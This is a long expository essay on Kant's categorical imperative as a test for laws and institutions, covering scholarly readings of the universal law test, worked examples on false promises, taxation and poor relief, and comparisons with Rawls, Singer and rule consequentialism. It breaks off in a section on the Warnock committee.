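# Kant's categorical imperative as a test for social policy and just institutions

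## What the categorical imperative says, and how it came to be applied to laws and institutions

The categorical imperative is the principle that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) considered the basis of all moral duty. In its best-known form, it is a command to act only on principles that could hold as law for everyone. Kant addressed it to individuals deciding what to do, but philosophers, economists and reformers have since applied it to taxes, labour markets and whole societies. Kant began that work himself, with tests for law that resemble the categorical imperative but are not quite the same.

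Kant stated the categorical imperative in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He discussed law and the state in *Theory and Practice* (1793), *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and *The Science of Right* (1797), which scholars writing in English usually call the *Doctrine of Right*.

### Maxims and the two formulas

An imperative, in Kant's usage, is a command of reason. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they depend on something the person already wants. The instruction to draw two arcs from the ends of a line, for example, applies only to someone who wants to cut the line exactly in half. A categorical imperative binds people whatever they want. Kant argues that, since it can't depend on any particular goal, it can require only that a person's principle, or maxim, conform to the idea of a law that holds for everyone. This gives the universal law formula: "Act only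 in accordance with that maxim through which you can at the same ..." it to "become a universal law". In another version, which is easier to picture, the person imagines that acting on a maxim would make it a law of nature, so that everyone acted on it as regularly as stones fall.

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, stating what they will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E". Kant's most famous example is a borrower's maxim: when I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, though I know I never will, to get myself out of trouble. Because the purpose is part of the maxim, two people can do the same thing on different maxims. One shopkeeper may declare her full income because she fears an audit, and another because she thinks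 she owes the tax.

The philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, among others, read the formula as a procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps. A person first states the maxim, and then recasts it as a law of nature under which everyone acts that way in those circumstances. The third step is to ask whether anyone could conceive of acting on the maxim in a world with that law. If so, the fourth is to ask whether one could rationally will to act on it there. The maxim is permissible if it passes both of these tests.

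A maxim contains a contradiction in conception if it could not exist, or could not work, as a law for everyone. Promising falsely to repay a loan fails this way, because if everyone short of money did it, no lender would believe them.

A maxim leads to a contradiction in the will when it could exist as a law for everyone, but a rational person could not will it to be one. Refusing all help to others fails in this way, because anyone may come to need help, and a person who had willed this law would have given up their own hope of getting it.

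Philosophers interpret these contradictions differently, but on any interpretation the two kinds lead to different duties. Nobody may act on a maxim that fails in conception. If a maxim fails only in the will, the duty is looser. People must sometimes help others, but they have some choice about when and how much.

Kant held that there is only one categorical imperative, but he stated it more than once. His second statement, the humanity formula, is "Act so that you use humanity", in yourself or in anyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Humanity here is the capacity to set one's own ends and pursue them by reasoning. The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town, as a rider uses a horse. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the passenger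 must deal with the driver on terms the driver could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare.

The false promise fails here too, because the lender cannot share the purpose of a borrower who does not intend to repay him. As for refusing help, Kant grants that humanity could survive if people merely left each other alone, but he calls this only a negative agreement with humanity as an end. To treat others fully as ends, a person must also further their ends as far as he can.

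### From a person's principle to a public rule

Both formulas are for someone deciding how to act. A policy is a public rule enforced by courts and police, and it is hard to say what its maxim would be. Legislators may vote for the same tax for different reasons, one to pay for schools and another to please a donor. If a maxim includes a purpose, the tax has either no maxim or too many. The people who pay the tax also have their own purposes, and they must pay it whatever those are.

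Showing that I ought to do something does not show that anyone may force me to do it. This gap is wide for the looser duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that nobody can compel a particular act under such a duty, because the duty always leaves some room for the individual's own inclinations. So anyone who argues from "it is wrong never to help" to "the state may collect money for helping" must also show why the state may use force.

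Kant responded by writing a separate principle for law. He uses the word "right" for the set of conditions under which people's free choices can fit together under common laws. His universal principle of right is that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Universality is still required, but a person's purpose no longer matters. When a merchant buys stock, Kant observes, the question of right is whether buyer and seller both chose freely, not whether the merchant will make a profit. Motive is also irrelevant. A creditor's right to repayment is an authority to have the debtor forced to pay, not a power to make him feel obliged.

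Kant argues that a wrong hinders somebody's freedom. Force that stops the wrong counters that hindrance, so it is consistent with freedom under universal laws. On this view, the idea of a right already includes the authority to compel others to respect it.

Scholars dispute whether this principle follows from the categorical imperative. Paul Guyer argues in *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024) that it does. He reads all of Kant's morality as resting on the value of people's freedom to set their own ends, and right as the part of morality that protects this freedom, by force if necessary, where people's actions could interfere with one another. Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek hold that the *Doctrine of Right* stands on its own. The structure of the work supports Guyer, since Kant published the doctrine as the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* and gave no sign of breaking with predecessors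 who had treated right as a branch of morality. But Kant also calls the law of right a postulate "not capable of further proof", which would be odd if he had just derived it from another principle. The dispute matters for judging policy because a legislator could use Kant's test for laws and reject his ethics if Wood and Willaschek are correct, while on Guyer's reading anyone who accepts the test also accepts part of the ethics.

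Kant applied the categorical imperative directly to at least one public institution, punishment. He describes the penal law as a categorical imperative, and he forbids the state to punish anyone merely as a means to some other good. He considers a proposal by doctors to spare a condemned man if he agrees to dangerous experiments and survives them. Kant thought a court would reject the offer with scorn, even though the results might benefit everyone, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice. The ban on punishing people merely as a means is recognisably the humanity formula, and it binds judges and lawmakers.

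### What exactly is on trial

Someone who wants to judge "taxation" by Kant's lights could be judging any of three things.

The maxim of a person who evades a tax is "I will under-report my income whenever the tax office is unlikely to notice, in order to keep more of it." The universal law formula applies directly to this maxim, and Kant's general account of wrongdoing fits the evader well. Kant writes that when we break a duty, we do not want our maxim to become a law, but want the opposite rule to stay in force for everyone else while we make an exception for ourselves. The evader wants the roads mended and the courts open, and counts on other people to pay for them.

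The law that sets a tax can be tested separately from the maxim of someone who evades it. Kant's own standard for legislation, the general will test, is whether a whole people could possibly agree to the law. He gives the example of a wartime levy. If the levy falls on all subjects in proportion, they cannot call it unjust merely because it is heavy and they think the war unnecessary. If it falls on some estate owners and exempts others of the same class, it is unjust, because a whole people could never agree to it. Someone who evades either levy acts on the same maxim, so testing that maxim cannot distinguish the fair levy from the unfair one. It is an easy mistake to infer that a tax is just because nobody could will tax evasion as a universal law.

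The last is the whole system of property and taxes. An institution here is a lasting public system of rules, such as property, taxation or marriage, that gives people roles, rights and duties. A tax can be even-handed within an institution that favors some people over others. Kant says it would be unjust if only an arbitrarily selected class could acquire land. If a country with such a rule taxed every landowner at the same rate, the tax would treat landowners alike, but everyone else would still be unable to acquire land.

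Kant also gives a reason why taxes and property are hard to judge separately. He represents a country's land as belonging, in idea, to a single public owner, through whom private people hold their plots, and he bases the state's right to tax landowners on that idea. If he is right, a landowner cannot treat the tax as taking something that was his before there was any public law. Someone who thinks full property rights exist before any state will reject this, and will initially see the tax as much more like a taking. That person and Kant may agree about the tax evader and still disagree about the tax, because they disagree about the system of property behind it.

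### The popular question

In everyday argument, people tend to ask whether you would want to live in a society built on a principle, rather than state a maxim. Kant came close to this wording in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he imagines a world in which everyone deceives when it is to their advantage, or looks on other people's need with complete indifference. He asks whether, "if you belonged to such an order of things", your will would assent to being there. He says everyone does in fact judge actions by this rule.

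Kant cautioned, however, that a man who cheats in secret knows his cheating will not make everyone else cheat. The imagined world is therefore a model for judging a maxim rather than a prediction, and the duty to be honest does not rest on fear of ending up in that world. In the same passage, Kant warned against basing good and evil on happiness and the consequences people experience, as the popular question tends to lead people to do.

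One difference between Kant's formula and the test applied to laws and institutions is what people use it to test. "Everyone keeps what they earn" could be a miser's maxim, a slogan for a tax cut or the founding rule of a constitution, and a person can agree to it without having decided which is meant.

The two tests also differ in what counts as failure. A principle fails the popular question when the respondent would dislike the result, whereas a maxim fails Kant's formula when willing it as law involves a contradiction. I might hate to live where everyone gets up at five in the morning, but willing the early risers' maxim as law involves no contradiction. Conversely, some people might be content in a society whose principle Kant rejects. He made this point against the rule that you should not do to others what you do not want done to you. Many people, he remarks, would gladly give up others'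 help if they could be excused from helping in return. Such people would sincerely say that they want to live in a society without mutual aid. For Kant their contentment is irrelevant, because the test is whether a rational being who may come to need help could will that nobody ever give it.

The answer to the popular question can also depend on the income, health and taste for risk of the person answering. A surgeon with savings and a labourer with a bad back may give opposite answers about the same society without either being confused. Kant's law, however, is supposed to hold for every rational being. Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it, is the best-known attempt to deal with this problem.

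Still, the popular question has one advantage. People can apply it directly to a whole society without first identifying a maxim, which is probably why they use it to discuss policy.

### A proposal to end poor relief

One case can illustrate all these tests. A government taxes its citizens and spends part of the money on relief for the destitute, meaning people who cannot pay for necessities such as food and shelter from their own work or property. A bill would abolish the relief and cut taxes by the same amount. Private charity would remain legal, but nobody would have to give, and property and contract law would not change. Supporters argue that people should help one another voluntarily and that the money belongs to those who earned it. Opponents reply that a destitute person's survival would then depend on finding a willing donor.

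Kant wrote in 1797 that the state may compel those with means to support people who cannot provide for their most basic needs, and that it may do so by taxation without waiting for voluntary gifts. This is evidence of what he thought his principles implied, but it does not settle whether he was right. He also thought they implied that women, servants and day labourers should have no vote, and few people who use his tests today would agree.

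The bill can be judged in the same ways as a tax. A voter who backs it acts on a maxim, perhaps to pay less or to make room for charity. The repeal would itself be a law. It would leave in place an institution, a system of property in which a person who owns nothing and cannot work has no legal claim to support from public funds.

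## What would happen to a practice if everyone acted on the principle

A person tests for a contradiction in conception by imagining her maxim as a law of nature and asking whether she could still act on it. Kant also assumes that everyone in the imagined world knows about the law, which matters in his false promise example.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which translates the universal law formula into formal logic, sets out the test as a short derivation. The agent wills a world in which the universal law is true, wills to act on the maxim in that same world, and checks whether a contradiction follows. The contradiction appears only when the agent combines the two. A world without loans is possible, and so is a man who lies to get a loan, but he cannot get one in that world. The system also counts a maxim as impermissible unless there is a proof that it is permissible, which puts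 the burden of proof on the person who wants to act.

### False promises in a loan market

Kant's borrower promises to repay a loan, knowing he never will. Suppose lenders can earn 5 per cent on safe loans, and borrowers who default repay nothing. If a share p of borrowers repay, a lender who charges interest rate r gets back p(1 + r) on average for each pound lent. To earn as much as on a safe loan, he needs p(1 + r) = 1.05, so he must charge r = 1.05/p − 1.

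| Share of borrowers who repay | Interest rate the lender needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 110% |
| 10% | 950% |
| 0% | no rate is high enough |

A dishonest borrower has no reason to mind higher rates, because he won't pay them. Even at 950 per cent he gets his money, as long as somebody will lend. Honest borrowers would probably have given up long before then, which would further reduce the share who repay. The dishonest borrower's method fails only when nobody repays, since a lender then gets nothing back whatever rate he charges. Making the maxim a universal law brings this about immediately, because everyone who is short of money then lies about repaying.

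Nobody can make a real promise if both sides know it will be broken, so the borrower's plan fails at once. The argument therefore does not depend on trust eroding as defaults increase, as Pauline Kleingeld stresses in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017). The middle rows of the table would matter to a bank regulator, but they do not affect Kant's verdict. A country where half of all borrowers cheat may still have a loan market that a cheat can use.

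The argument depends on lenders knowing whom to distrust. Suppose that half of all applicants are short of money and lie about repaying, the other half are prosperous and repay, and lenders cannot tell them apart. If the prosperous half accept an interest rate of 110 per cent, lending continues, and the false promise works even as a universal law. Kant excludes this by assuming that nobody in the imagined world would believe the promise. That assumption is reasonable if lenders can see who is in need, but it does not follow from the maxim.

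### What contradicts what

Kant's readers mostly agree that the false promise fails the test, but they disagree about where the contradiction is. Christine Korsgaard, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), distinguishes logical, teleological and practical readings of the contradiction. She finds language in Kant to support all three and thinks he may not have noticed the differences, so she chooses among them mainly on philosophical grounds.

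On the logical reading, the act itself becomes inconceivable. If lenders accept no promises of repayment, such promises no longer exist, so the borrower is trying to make a promise that cannot be made. This is a familiar kind of contradiction, and recognising it requires no special theory of the will.

This reading has difficulty ruling out violence. Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of it, imagined a mother whose maxim is to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this maxim leaves out the mother's reason, and substitutes a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world in which every parent did this would be horrible, but it could exist. Korsgaard calls promising a conventional action, which is possible only because people generally follow the rules of a practice. Killing is a natural action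 that depends only on the laws of nature, so it would remain possible however often people did it.

Dietrichson answered that such maxims fail at the later stage, through a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard rejects this because Kant links that kind of failure to the looser duties, whereas the duty not to kill a child is strict and the state may enforce it.

The teleological reading assumes that acts and instincts have natural purposes. A maxim fails if, as a universal law, it would make an act or instinct badly suited to its purpose. Promises exist to create trust, and they cannot do so if every needy borrower lies. This reading also seems to cover natural actions. Kant argues that suicide from self-love is wrong because self-love exists to preserve life, so a law that made it destroy life would contradict itself.

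Korsgaard replies that a person who wants to die does not care whether the instinct for self-preservation works properly, and can will that the instinct and its purpose both disappear. H. J. Paton, the main defender of the teleological reading, relied instead on a harmony of human purposes that any rational person would will. But he admitted that his argument about false promises works only if promises are essential to that harmony. A borrower who thinks people could manage without promises has not contradicted himself.

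Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which the borrower defeats his own purpose. He wants money, and in a world where every needy borrower lies, a false promise will not get him any. He needs people to believe promises because he plans to use one, whether or not promises are good for society or belong to the natural order. Korsgaard considers this her answer to Hegel, who objected that the test takes the practice for granted. The borrower's lie works only because other people are honest, so in a sense he also uses them as mere means.

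Her main argument starts from Kant's account of ordinary planning. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, so far as they are rational, because willing something means thinking of oneself as bringing it about. The borrower's plan rests on the rule "if you want ready cash, make a false promise". When he wills his maxim as a law, he wills a world in which that rule is false. His will therefore contradicts itself, even if the world he imagines is logically possible.

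The practical reading also avoids circular reasoning. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never shows a contradiction in immoral rules, only consequences that nobody would choose. A defender of Kant could reply that rational people oppose bad consequences by definition, but that would build morality into the idea of reason, when Kant wanted to show that reason leads to morality. The practical reading assumes only that a rational person does not frustrate her own ends. Korsgaard can use the same assumption to explain contradictions in the will, where the purpose that fails is one that every rational will must have.

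Korsgaard can extend the reading to some violence, too. Suppose a man who is second in line for a job murders the front-runner. He wants to keep the job as well as get it, but if everyone got jobs this way, he would be the next victim. Korsgaard calls the example silly but thinks its point is sound, because people who want something normally want to be secure in having it. She compares the murder to cheating in an entrance examination. If everyone cheated, colleges would drop the examination and select students some other way.

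Killing out of hatred or for revenge is harder for Korsgaard's reading to rule out, as she admits, because the killer wants only the immediate result and would get it even if everyone acted as he does. She thinks the humanity formula handles these cases easily. Her reading therefore works best for cheating within a practice, where all three readings give much the same answer. This limitation matters less for judging taxes, contracts or welfare, which are practices, than for giving a complete account of murder.

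### Willing a maxim for oneself and for everyone

Kleingeld instead looks for a contradiction between willing a maxim as one's own principle and willing it as a law for everyone. On her reading, Kant's formula requires that a person be able to will both "at the same time," words she thinks most commentators have treated as dispensable. It is contradictory to will that I eat chocolate and also that nobody, including me, eats chocolate. Similarly, the borrower wills that he get easy money by a false promise and also wills a world in which nobody can.

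On the practical reading, the contradiction is the defeat of the borrower's purpose. For Kleingeld, that defeat only produces the contradiction, which is between the borrower's two acts of will. Kleingeld's reading fits Kant's repeated statement that immoral maxims contradict themselves. It also fits some notes, probably from 1764–65, in which Kant describes a thief as willing from a private point of view what he rejects from a public one.

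Jens Timmermann, in *A tale of two conflicts* (2018), agrees that the words "at the same time" matter but defends the practical reading. He argues that the agent is part of the world she imagines, so the contradiction must arise inside that world. He thinks Kleingeld has instead described a conflict within the will of an immoral person.

Kleingeld replied in 2021 that belonging to the imagined world does not mean having to make the judgement there. Nobody can enter an inconceivable world, even in thought, to decide anything. She also denies that immoral people have contradictory wills. A man who lies to a lender is making an exception for himself, which is not contradictory. He encounters the contradiction only if he asks whether he could will his own principle for everyone. She seems right, since a person can swindle others successfully without being confused.

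Michael Walschots argues in *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2023) that if a maxim makes no sense as a law, the first mistake is to will it as a law, and any clash with the private maxim comes second. Mark Timmons likewise objects that Kleingeld's contradiction is superfluous, because once we know that a maxim cannot be a law, we already know that it fails the test.

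Kleingeld, in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023), answers with an analogy. A learner who cannot start the engine fails the driving test itself, not a separate test of starting engines, even though the examiner need not see her drive. Similarly, a maxim that cannot be a law fails the whole requirement of being willed in both ways. Kleingeld grants that we can know the maxim fails without spelling out the contradiction between the two acts of willing.

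The analogy is a better answer to Timmons than to Walschots, who also asks why trying to will an impossible law should commit me to willing that nobody act on my maxim. Perhaps I have failed to will anything. Kleingeld's 2017 article relies here on the premise that if I know one thing necessarily and immediately implies another, then in willing the first I will the second. This premise is plausible when I can conceive of the law, but less clearly so when I can't.

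Kleingeld claims that her reading handles violence better than Korsgaard's. She describes surgeons who secretly kill healthy passers-by to give their organs to a larger number of patients. If all surgeons did this, they would achieve their purpose on a grand scale, so there is no contradiction on Korsgaard's practical reading. Kleingeld replies that a rational person wills the means to her own future ends and cannot also will that others kill her whenever her death would save more people. But she accepts that such a world is conceivable, so her reading, like Korsgaard's, does not make murder inconceivable as a law. The maxim fails at the later stage, as Dietrichson said of the mother's, although Kleingeld denies that this turns the ban on killing into a loose duty.

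### Harmless maxims that fail

Barbara Herman gives the example of a person who plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty while her neighbours are at church. If everyone who wanted a quiet game did the same, the courts would be full. Her plan works only because others act differently, so on the practical reading it seems to fail the test just as the false promise does, even though she has done nothing wrong.

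F. H. Bradley made a similar complaint about charity. If everyone helped the poor, he argued, there would be no poor left to help, so the duty to help them would destroy itself. Korsgaard replies convincingly that the purpose of helping is to relieve people's need, and a world without poverty fulfils that purpose. But her reply doesn't work for the tennis player who wants an empty court, because the court would be crowded if everyone acted on the same principle.

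Wieland, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, suggests that the tennis player differs from the free rider in how she responds to other people's preferences. She plans around when others want to play, so if the neighbours took up tennis on Sunday mornings, she would come in the afternoon. Her principle is to play when other people do not want the court, and everyone could act on that. A free rider does not adapt in this way. A tax evader, for example, knows that other people would also like to keep their money, but he evades the tax anyway.

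This reply seems right about the tennis player, but it makes the verdict depend on what she would do in circumstances that may never arise. Someone who would push in front of her neighbours might use the same court at the same hour but act on a worse maxim.

On Kleingeld's account, competing can pass the test even though not everyone can win, because everyone can try to win, and many games are impossible unless all the players do. A player accepts limits that the rules set and her opponents have agreed to. The same reasoning would allow a shop to try to outsell its rivals, but only if the market's rules are themselves justifiable, as Kleingeld requires of a game's rules.

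### Bad maxims that pass

A person can also try to escape the test by describing his maxim very narrowly. Suppose the borrower's maxim is to make a false promise when he is short of money, it is the third Tuesday in March, and he has a cousin in Hull. So few people would ever meet these conditions that, even if all of them lied, lenders would lose almost nothing and would go on lending.

One reply to highly specific maxims is that everyone would know the law, including its details. If the maxim allowed false promises only from men with a red door and a cousin in Hull on a particular Tuesday, a lender who met such a man that day would expect a false promise and refuse to lend. This works when lenders can check the details. If the maxim instead specifies what the borrower dreamed last night, lenders cannot check, and the false promise may succeed.

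A better reply is that a maxim is the principle on which someone actually acts. The borrower would have told the same lie on a Wednesday or with a different front door. Anyone testing his maxim should leave out every detail that did not affect his decision, which brings back Kant's original example. However, the test then relies on people's honesty about their own reasons. Others can challenge the borrower's account of his reasons, but they may be unable to prove him wrong.

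It is hard to replace honesty in stating a maxim with a rule about wording. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which turns Korsgaard's practical reading into formal logic, accepts a maxim as well formed only if its circumstances do not already contain the act and the goal. This condition does not exclude irrelevant details such as a Tuesday or a red door, because they are neither act nor goal.

Legislators can also write a general rule so narrowly that it favors particular people. A tax exemption for companies founded in a particular town in a particular year might benefit one party donor without naming him. Because no single person's intention lies behind a statute, a critic cannot simply ask what its author would have done if the circumstances had been slightly different. But she can ask whether the limits serve the law's stated purpose, which people can at least argue about in public.

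### Strictness at other people's expense

The test can also apply directly to a rule. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *The 'Categorical Imperative' in Jewish Law* (2007–08), used it in a dispute about the sabbatical year, when Jewish law restricts farming in Israel. An arrangement called the sale permit lets farmers keep working their land by formally selling it for the year. Rabbi Yoel Friedman supported the permit for farmers who needed it, but he wanted a supply scheme for observant consumers to exclude those farmers' produce. He reasoned that the farmers would lose nothing because less strict customers would buy it. Rabbi Meir Nehorai was astonished that observant Jews would leave the farmers to depend on the secular public.

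Abraham sides with Nehorai. If everyone were as observant as these consumers, nobody would buy the produce and the permit would be useless. The strict shopper and the tennis player both rely on other people choosing differently, but the shopper also endorses the permit. Its purpose is to let farmers earn a living, and it would fail if everyone shopped as he does. As Abraham reconstructs Friedman's position, nobody has to act as though a rule were universal until it is.

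In a later essay, *Another Look at the Categorical Imperative in Halakha*, Abraham turns this into a general principle that halakha, or Jewish law, cannot require conduct that is possible only because other people do not follow the same rule. He accepts that a person may be stricter than his neighbours, and that a decree most people ignored may still have been one that everyone could have kept. He objects to a man who refuses to rely on an eruv, a boundary within which many authorities permit carrying on the Sabbath, but who goes for a walk while his wife pushes the pram. If the couple would never give up the walk, the man does not really want everyone to be as strict as he is.

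Abraham uses the principle to override outright prohibitions as well. He agrees with most rabbinic authorities that Jewish law forbids taking disputes to Israel's state courts. But private rabbinical tribunals cannot compel witnesses, and they depend on the state's police and courts to back their rulings. If everyone boycotted the state courts, the tribunals would lose their force. Abraham concludes that even individuals should not boycott the state courts. Like Kant's borrower, a person who boycotts them relies on an institution that could not survive if everyone did the same.

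Abraham's argument about the police is different. Observant Jews can avoid police work on the Sabbath because others do it, and he argues that society would collapse if nobody answered even routine calls. He may be right, but a society with no police on Saturdays is conceivable. His objection is that people could not live decently in it, which is closer to asking whether anyone would want to live there.

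Abraham also has to decide how much of the world to change in imagination. He says the test concerns people as they are, since otherwise one could imagine away crime and need no courts at all. This is his answer to a possible objection that if all Jews were observant, the state's courts would apply Jewish law and nobody would need to boycott them. In the sabbatical case, however, he does imagine the secular public becoming observant. He also takes "everyone" to mean everyone the law binds, so he sees no contradiction in asking a non-Jew to do work that the Sabbath forbids to Jews. Anyone who applies the test to a public rule must also choose what to hold fixed and whom to count, and these choices can change the verdict.

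### The bill to end poor relief

A voter might support repealing tax-funded relief for the poor to keep more of her income. If everyone acted on that maxim, the bill would pass and taxpayers would keep more, so her purpose would succeed. Her plan also does not depend on relief continuing, in the way that a lying borrower's plan depends on lenders believing promises. The repeal is conceivable as a law too, because people can own property, trade and pay taxes in a state that gives nothing to the destitute. The proposal therefore passes this step, as does even a maxim of never helping anyone.

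## Would you want to live in a society built on the principle?

A maxim of never helping anyone passes the first half of Kant's test, but he rejects it in the second half, where he asks whether a rational person could will a world in which nobody helped anyone. That second half is the part of his test closest to the popular question of whether you would want to live in such a world.

### The man who refuses to help

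Kant imagines a man who is doing well and sees others in hardship that he could relieve. The man would not take anything from them or even envy them, but he does not want to help them. Kant concedes that if everyone thought this way, the human race would survive, and would even do better than in a world where people chatter about sympathy, occasionally practise it, and cheat one another whenever they can. But Kant thinks nobody can will indifference as a law of nature, because anyone may come to need help.

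The man can picture a world without help, and might be quite cheerful about it, but he cannot will it without contradicting himself. The contradiction comes from the principle that Korsgaard used against the lying borrower, that a rational person who wills an end also wills the means. Suppose he falls through the ice on a lake. Whatever he wants from life, he now needs someone to pull him out. Normally he has no power over whether strangers help, but in the thought experiment he chooses the law they will follow. As a rational person with ends, he wills that help be available when nothing else will save him, yet he also wills a law under which it never is.

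A Stoic might try to escape the argument for a duty to help others by giving up in advance every end that could ever require help. Barbara Herman answers in *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984) that a person cannot give up some ends, because he needs them in order to have any others. Someone can give up sailing, but not the capacity to think and choose, which he would need even to be a Stoic. If she is right, the argument is strongest for a duty to help people meet their most basic needs, and gives much less support to a duty to help with their optional projects.

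Kant also argues that nobody can will a world in which everyone neglects their talents, since a rational being wants abilities that serve all kinds of possible purposes. This is less convincing, because a person with modest aims may already have all the abilities they need. Allen Wood points out, in a note to his translation of Kant, that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant derives only one ethical duty, helping others, from universal law, and the other fifteen from the humanity formula. Wood explains that every rational being can be assumed to pursue happiness, and therefore to want other people's voluntary help, and that no other end can support a duty in this way. The contradiction in the will is therefore of limited use for judging policies. It applies to poverty and rescue, but a critic of a planning law would struggle to find an end that the law frustrates and every rational being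 must have.

The argument also rules out only the maxim of never helping. Someone who helps sometimes, and chooses when, can will that everyone do the same without giving up all hope of help for himself.

### Rawls's adjusted social world

Rawls's *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000) sets out Kant's test in a four-step form that makes it look much more like a judgement about a society. The agent first states her maxim, then generalises it to everyone, and then turns it into a law of nature. Finally, she adds the new law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like once the effects had settled down.

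Rawls calls the result an adjusted social world. To pass the test for a contradiction in conception, the agent must be able to intend to act on her maxim as a member of that world. To pass the test for a contradiction in the will, she must also be able to will that world and affirm her membership of it.

It matters that the agent judges the society after people have adapted to the principle. In a world of universal indifference, people would presumably save more, stay closer to their families and pay for rescue services. These substitutes for kindness would not cover everyone. A man unconscious by the road could not hire a rescuer, and someone born with a severe disability may never have had anything to save.

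Rawls noticed that Kant's argument, as it stands, would rule out every law, because any law could frustrate something I want. I cannot will a world of indifference because I might want help, but I might also want to refuse to help others in a world where everyone has to. Rawls therefore has the agent compare the two worlds by "true human needs", which people have simply because they are human. A world of mutual aid protects those needs, and helping usually only delays some less important plan. He also has the agent set aside her particular desires and reason as if she did not know her place in the world the law would produce, a condition close to the veil of ignorance in his own theory.

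These additions make the argument work, but it is debatable how much of it is still Kant's. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, writes that Rawls treated the categorical imperative as a way of thinking in which we respect others by not seeking special treatment for ourselves, but did not consider it a particularly good way to work out what morality requires, and relied on his own theory of justice for that. Still, the additions would stop a person's income and tastes from deciding whether she would want to live in a society built on the principle.

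### "What if everyone did that?"

Parents and sergeants put the question as "What would happen if everyone did that?" *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* gives the example of Molly, who thinks one presidential candidate would do more for people's welfare than the other. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, and getting to the polls is a nuisance. If only the consequences of her own act matter, perhaps she should stay at home. People who object to this reasoning tend to ask her the same question.

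The American philosopher Marcus Singer turned this reproach into what he called the generalisation argument, which holds that if it would be disastrous, or merely undesirable, for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. Singer's argument requires only a result that is bad for people in general, not a contradiction, whereas Kant looks for a conflict with what the agent herself must will. This makes Singer's argument easier to apply to non-voters and tax evaders.

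It is also easier to misuse. The philosopher Brad Hooker points out that sitting in a particular canoe is not wrong, although the canoe would sink if everyone sat in it. Singer's *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) rules out some cases of this kind by holding that the argument does not apply when it would also be bad if nobody did the thing. We would starve if everyone became a dentist, but we also need some dentists. This rule does not help with the canoe, which could stay empty without harming anyone. The paddler's act has to be described more accurately, as sitting in a canoe that has room.

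Changing how an act is described can also excuse a free rider. Suppose a lawn can survive 50 crossings a day, and 1,000 people would each save a minute by walking across it. One person crossing does no damage, but if all 1,000 cross, the grass dies. Singer's argument therefore seems to forbid crossing. But if the act is "crossing when fewer than 50 others have crossed today", everyone can do it and the lawn survives. Like Kant, Singer needs to explain which details belong in the description.

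Rule consequentialists try to offer a more complete theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines the full version as choosing rules solely by how good their consequences are and using those rules to decide which acts are wrong. George Berkeley, who may have been its earliest advocate, wrote in 1712 that people should frame rules for the good of mankind but let the rules guide their conduct. In Hooker's modern version, the right code is the one that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. He measures results by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

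How much priority they get can decide which society ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two imaginary societies, each with 10,000 people in one group and 100,000 in another.

| | Welfare of each person in the smaller group | Welfare of each person in the larger group | Total welfare | Total if the smaller group's welfare counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 1,050,000 |
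| Second society | 8 | 9 | 980,000 | 1,300,000 |

The first society has the higher total welfare, but the second ranks higher if the welfare of the worse-off group counts more than about 1.43 times as much. Rule consequentialists have to choose a weight, and they can't derive it from the idea of a universal rule.

Kant's remark about the indifferent world shows how his approach differs from rule consequentialism. If he is right that honest, indifferent people would do better than hypocrites, a rule consequentialist choosing between only those two codes would have to pick indifference. Kant would still say that nobody can will indifference as a universal law. But his test also permits many rules that rule consequentialists reject because better ones are available. Rule consequentialists can answer more questions about policy than he can, but they need a theory of what makes lives go well,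 and he did not want morality to depend on one.

*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* proposes keeping the focus on acts and changing the theory of choice instead. If other supporters of Molly's candidate decide as she does, their decisions are linked to hers even though she does not cause them, and she should take that link into account. This is an ingenious defence of voting, but it depends on other people actually reasoning like Molly, whereas Kant's imagined law applies even to someone whose reasoning nobody else shares.

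### Mary Warnock's committee

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee reported in 1984. The report's foreword, which a minister read to the House of Lords that October, acknowledged that moral feelings varied widely but found that people generally wanted "some principles or other" (Hansard, 1984). The reason it gave, quoted in The Spectator (1984), was that a society with no inhibiting limits "would be a society without moral scruples. And this nobody wants".

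Cavaliere (2017) explains in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* that the committee could not settle whether an embryo is a person, so it set that question aside and considered what kind of society people could praise and live in with a clear conscience. Critics on both sides thought this was a dodge. They argued that nobody could decide whether to protect embryos without first deciding what an embryo is.

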